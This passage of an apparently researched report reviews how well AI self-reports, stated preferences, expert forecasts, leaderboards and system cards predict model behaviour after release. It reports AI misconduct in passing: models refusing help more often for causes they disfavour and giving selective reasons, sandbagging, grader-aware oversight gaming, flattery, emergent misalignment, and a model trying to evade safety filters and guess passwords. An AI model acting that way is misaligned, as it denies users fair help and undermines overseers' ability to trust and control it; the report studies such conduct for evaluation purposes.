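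In a more direct approach, the researchers showed models groups of questions and trained them to report how often they had answered "yes" to similar questions. The models became much better at describing this tendency, even for kinds of question left out of the training. But the training also changed how they answered the questions, so a description that matched a model's behaviour before training might not match it afterwards.

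After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about itself correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar say that the predictions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, also partly described its old behaviour. Their published figures are hard to reconcile with this, since Llama's predictions correlated more strongly with its new behaviour (0.93) than with its old behaviour (0.74).

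A developer could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, and the description and the behaviour might eventually agree. But the gains from learning about one family of questions didn't consistently extend to predictions on the sycophancy or exam tests. The developer also has to measure a behaviour before teaching the model about it, and so has little need to ask the model how it would behave.

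### Preferences that do predict behaviour

Models' stated preferences have predicted what they do better than their stated rates have, at least for some behaviour. In the UK AISI study *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) presented five models with all 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients and asked which recipient they preferred in each. In separate conversations, the models then advised a simulated user on where to donate. Their preferences and advice had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98.

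That is far higher than anything in the table above, but the task was also far easier. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and the researchers acknowledged to the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to follow their own tastes. The models' preferences were also very stable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) similarly reports that a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices between outcomes predicted 94 per cent of its other choices. Preferences must be consistent to predict anything, but consistency only shows that the model answers similar questions in similar ways.

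The models often declined to say where someone should donate, so Slama and colleagues counted how many times they had to repeat each request to get a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Users would have no way of knowing that the model's preferences affected whether they got help.

Preferences were much worse at predicting how well the models worked. The researchers gave the models a reading test and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The researchers detected no effect on harder tasks that involved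 searching the web or solving security puzzles, but they say the experiment was too small to find a slight one.

This matters because models might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than they could. If models quietly worked less hard for causes they disliked, their stated preferences would be a useful warning. These experiments found little sign of that, but Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and did not look for strategic behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason their way to a plan.

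The study also did not test whether another model's preferences would predict a model's donation advice equally well, a type of control that made a large difference in the later study. A model's preferences may predict its advice only because most models favour the same recipients, in which case asking this particular model would have added little.

The models' stated reasons for refusing bear on whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its behavior. In the reading test, one model was more likely to say that helping would be cheating when the prize would go to a recipient it ranked low. An observer who believed that explanation would wrongly expect the model to object equally often whoever received the prize. An explanation might still help when it mentions details that affect the next decision, but none of these studies compares an observer's predictions with and without explanations.

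### How the answer options change the result

The size of the gap between what models say and what they choose depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They first asked each model which of two values mattered more in the abstract, which gave them its stated ranking. They then gave the model dilemmas with two possible actions, inferred a second ranking from its choices, and compared the two.

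When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama-3.1-405B, this raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When a model has no real leaning on a question, its forced answer is close to random, and removing such answers leaves the preferences that are strong enough to affect a choice.

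When the models could also answer "equal" or "it depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. They chose the neutral option so often that too few decisions remained to rank the values reliably. The same model could therefore look fairly consistent or not consistent at all, depending on which answers the researchers allowed.

Which of these figures is most useful depends on what is being forecast. The setup with the highest correlation suits a system that must choose between two actions, such as approving or rejecting an application. A chatbot can usually also hedge, decline or ask for more information, and a ranking of values may then not predict its behaviour well. Researchers also have to exclude some models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) studied three models but had to leave Claude out of its main comparison because the model was too neutral to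 have consistent stated preferences.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap between a model's stated ranking and its choices by putting the ranking in its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This made a few models slightly more consistent and many others less consistent, including all the Claude models. The result suggests that the gap doesn't come from models failing to recall their rankings, because a reminder should then have helped.

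*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found a gap when it compared models' stated preferences with their choices in three games where a player can gain at the expense of others. Without special instructions, the models' answers suggested more concern for other players and the environment than their moves did. Their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another.

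That last result seems to conflict with the poor performance of proxy scenarios, since both use behaviour in one setting to predict behaviour in another. The games probably had more in common with one another than an invented scenario has with the test it stands in for. Watching a model predicts its behaviour better than asking it only if the observed situation resembles the one being predicted in the ways that affect the model's choice.

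### From test behaviour to behaviour after release

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies arises because they test different things. Slama and colleagues test whether a model's preferences predict its advice on the same subject. Binder and colleagues test whether a model can predict one short reply after special training. Blandfort and Pawar test whether a model can predict how the rate of a behavior varies across situations, mostly without such training. A model could easily pass the first two tests and fail the third.

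Researchers disagree mainly about whether a model that correctly predicts its own behaviour is showing self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues think it is when the model predicts itself better than an outside predictor that has studied its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar find almost no such advantage in models as developers release them, and think other models' measured behaviour is a stronger comparison. Their test is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to trust a self-report, because the developer wants to know about habits and will usually be asking a model that hasn't been trained to predict itself.

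All these studies, however, compare a model's statements with its behaviour in tests or simulated conversations, not with its behaviour after release. A self-report that is wrong about a test could be more accurate about real use. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real programming work, models respected warnings more often in the real work, so a model's claim to be careful might have been false in the test but roughly true in real use. Conversely, if a model behaves well in a test because it recognises the test, the same claim could be true there but false in real use.

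Rates in real use are also much lower. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in about 0.2 per cent of its replies. If a developer asked a model with this rate how many times in 100 it would lie about tools, "zero" would be correct to the nearest whole number, but the developer would learn nothing from it. These studies did not test whether a model can tell a rate of 20 per 100,000 from one of 200 per 100,000.

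OpenAI could test this with little effort before its next release. It could ask the new model to estimate its rate for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 trial, then score those estimates, the replays and the forecast of "no change" against real conversations. It would also have to ask the model about AI assistants in general, because otherwise a good score might only reflect what the model had read about its predecessors.

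## How well do people foresee AI behaviour, and how do ratings change after launch?

Most people who predict what an AI system will do have never tested it. They see it handle a few requests and guess how it will handle others. For example, a manager who sees a chatbot summarise a meeting well may let it answer clients' emails, assuming it will do that well too.

### Guessing from one answer to the next

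Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people in an online survey how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate for the first question. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates, on questions from 79 tasks that included chemistry, law and moral philosophy.

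When the researchers paired questions at random, most people kept their first estimate. For example, they learned nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs of questions that would change people's minds, and used more of those. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time. A simpler predictor, based only on whether the answer people saw was right, did so 60 per cent of the time.

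People's guesses about where a model will succeed follow a different pattern from the model's actual successes. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a footballer ended up playing after some swaps. People who saw that answer became more confident that the model would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed.

This means that a better model can serve its user worse. In an example adapted from the paper, model A can do arithmetic and nothing else. Model B can also do advanced calculus but, oddly, not basic calculus. A user who sees A fail at calculus gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees B solve an advanced problem gives it all three kinds in equal amounts, and it gets a third of them wrong. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of question $x$ among those a user gives to model $f$, and $t(x,f)$ is 1 when the model answers correctly and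 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{performance in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x,f)$$

The sum has the same form as the one for a misbehaviour rate in real use, but here the mix of questions depends on what the user believes about the model.

Vafa and colleagues also conclude that stronger models can mislead people more when mistakes are costly. To show this they scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched the models' answers. If $b$ is the believed chance of a correct answer and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

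$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

and the researchers rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on the questions the model gets wrong. With equal weights GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With wrong answers counting 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

The finding that people misjudge which questions a model can answer seems much safer than the finding that better models make this worse, which has thin support. The gap between models is tiny, it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think. At the weighting used, the score mostly reflects how confident people would be about questions the model gets wrong, which is a little over 60 per cent for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. A user who demanded 99 per cent certainty wouldn't rely on either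 model at that level of confidence, so would never see most of the errors the score counts.

The survey was also about correct answers, not conduct, though the same habit could easily mislead people about conduct. Someone who sees a chatbot refuse a harmful request will probably expect it to refuse the same request in other words, but Angell and colleagues tried rewording requests and found that it may not.

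### Specialists and surprising conduct

At least one study has directly checked how well experts foresee AI behaviour. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code after they trained it on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they gave other researchers a long list of real and invented experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

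Asking beforehand was a good idea, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have guessed it. But rating how surprising a result would be is less precise than forecasting a rate. This result, like other publicised surprises, also can't show how often experts are wrong. Blandfort and Pawar's recorded predictions about how models would describe themselves are closer to an ordinary sample. Most of those predictions were right, but they were about the outcome of a study Blandfort and Pawar had designed.

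### The same people before and after use

People's opinions of a system often change once they have used it. They may be better informed, but other things may also have changed. The system may behave differently from before, or the developer may have replaced it with another version. Different people may be rating it, or the raters may be applying a different standard.

A study can rule out most of these by asking the same people about the same tools before and after. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did this in a 2025 trial of programming tools. The trial was about speed, which is a matter of capability, but it is useful here because METR also measured actual speed and could check the opinions from before and after against it.

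Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Afterwards they estimated how much time AI had saved them. The researchers also asked 88 outside experts to forecast the result and offered them money for accurate forecasts.

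For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the answers work out like this:

| | Minutes with AI | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 | 2.0 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | 1.9 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 | 1.6 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 | 1.5 |
| "No change" | 100 | 1.2 |
| Measured | 119 | – |

AI made the programmers slower. After many hours with the tools, they still believed it had saved them time, and had lowered their estimate of the saving by only four percentage points. A guess that AI made no difference would have been more accurate than the estimates of either the programmers or the experts.

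The programmers could tell which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts of how long each would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to estimate because nobody did the same task twice. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily have made the work seem faster.

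The slowdown may not apply far beyond this group. With 16 programmers, the 95 per cent interval ran from 2 to 39 per cent, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from large, mature projects to people writing something new. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. That could have made AI look less useful in the study than it was in the participant's work as a whole. It explains less of the error in the estimate made afterwards, because that estimate was about the tasks in the study.

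The same participant thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the original programmers 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less. Both intervals include zero effect, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original programmers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

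METR doesn't trust these figures. Some programmers refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. It believes that AI now speeds programmers up by more than the trial shows, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

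Between the two trials, the tools improved, six of the original 16 programmers dropped out, and the tasks that people were willing to submit changed. Better tools probably explain a good part of the shift from programmers being slower with AI to being faster, but the trials can't separate the effects of the three changes. A programmer who said in both 2025 and 2026 that AI saved a fifth of their time could have been wrong the first time and right the second without any change in their judgement.

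Changing the question can change a rating just as much. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their work and, separately, how much more valuable. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered with. For example, a researcher may get an elaborate interactive chart in a fraction of the time it once took, but the chart may hardly matter to the project.

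Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff had learned to correct for their optimism, although they may have overcorrected or do different work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unlikely to be typical, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

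Respondents expected the value of their work with AI to reach 2.5 times its level without AI by March 2027, up from 2 times in March 2026. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their expectations match their later opinions. A match wouldn't show that either is accurate, because in the 2025 trial the programmers' forecast and their later estimate were only four points apart, and both were about 40 points from the truth.

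### Scores that drop after release

Public leaderboards collect far more opinions than any survey. The best known is Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. When one model leads another by 100 points, voters prefer it about 64 per cent of the time.

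In April 2025 Meta promoted a new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score that put it second on the leaderboard. Meta had earned that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, and released a different version to the public. When the public version joined the leaderboard, it ranked around 32nd. The original score was a very poor predictor of how well people would like the released model because voters had rated a different version.

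Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. They also found that the site let a few large developers test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this element of luck by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Further votes would then pull the score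 down, and the model would appear to get worse after launch although it had not changed.

The gain from choosing can be larger with real versions, because they differ. The researchers submitted two versions of another model that had both done well in internal tests, and these scored 1,097 and 1,059. The paper's estimates from simulations are less consistent, putting the benefit at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this.

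Developers can also train a model to suit the voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test that closely follows the leaderboard, but the change helped little on other tasks. A model with a high score may therefore be good at pleasing people who compare two replies side by side, which is a poor guide to honesty. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update also pleased the people who tried it before launch.

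A model's rank can also fall simply because a better model arrives. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model took it on the 20th, and another Google model took it back on the 21st. The Google model that lost the lead on the 20th presumably answered questions just as it had the day before.

### What moves a developer's risk rating

Developers also rate their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rates the risk of seriously harmful outcomes from its models' misaligned actions as "very low". In September Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", a higher band. Each model has only one rating, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic changed its mind about Opus 5 after release. The higher rating for Opus 5.5 may not reflect worse behaviour, because risk also depends on what a model can do and what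 it has access to.

The Opus 5 card shows that a model can behave better than its predecessors and still pose more risk. Opus 5 was Anthropic's best-behaved model so far on the company's automated audit. Yet Anthropic considers the risk higher than it was for any model before Claude Mythos Preview, roughly because a very capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that AI risk in general is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment. He adds that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence that the risk is low.

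A label can also stay the same while the risk behind it rises. Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 "very low", each time adding that it was higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also gives a rating of "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Someone who followed only the label would have seen no change through these releases, then a step up to "low" in September. The underlying estimate may have changed more gradually, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic doesn't attach a number to either label.

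Anthropic reached its rating for Opus 5 largely by comparing the model with Claude Fable 5. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, that its tendencies were no more worrying, and that there was no new reason to fear it could act covertly, so the existing rating still applied. This sensibly avoids repeating a long assessment for every release, but a mistake in the original assessment would carry over to each model that inherits the rating.

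Developers sometimes amend a system card after release, which could in principle show how a model's conduct compared with what they expected. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had amended its card on three dates by the end of the month:

| Date | Main amendments | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Explains which alignment tests OpenAI built after training the model, and adds limitations | How OpenAI describes its evidence |
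| 9 September | Separates metagaming from "oversight gaming" and removes a comparison chart | The standard |
| 22 September | Corrects Astra's scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly | A measurement |
| 22 September | Adds Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests | The standard |
| 29 September | Adds "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra | The product |

None of these amendments reports that Astra behaved differently in use than in tests. Some still matter to anyone relying on the card. The one on limitations, for example, warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The model stayed the same, but people who read the card in the first six days had less warning about how far to trust the results.

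A new definition can alter a rating even if the model has not changed. OpenAI, for example, now uses "oversight gaming" only for metagaming that the model acts on in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. If a model reasoned about its grader in 100 tasks and acted on that reasoning in 10, a reader who compared the 100 in one card with the 10 in the next would mistakenly see a tenfold improvement.

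Adding dots is the change most likely to affect behaviour. An always-running agent encounters situations that a chatbot never does, and the tests OpenAI ran for Astra's original release may not cover them.

Anthropic's amendments to its earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 were smaller. The change log lists corrections such as a score changed from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent and a promise reworded to match an earlier card. Publishing such corrections makes a developer easier to trust than editing silently would. But the corrections concern what Anthropic said about its tests, and don't show whether the tests measured the model accurately.

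The Opus 5 card contains one figure that Anthropic could check against later use. While its staff were trying out the model, monitoring caught it attempting to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately. In one case, an unfinished version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. If Anthropic published the same rate for customers' use, measured by the same monitor, readers could see whether the model's conduct had changed, rather than just how people described it. Any difference would still need explaining, because customers set different tasks from Anthropic's staff.
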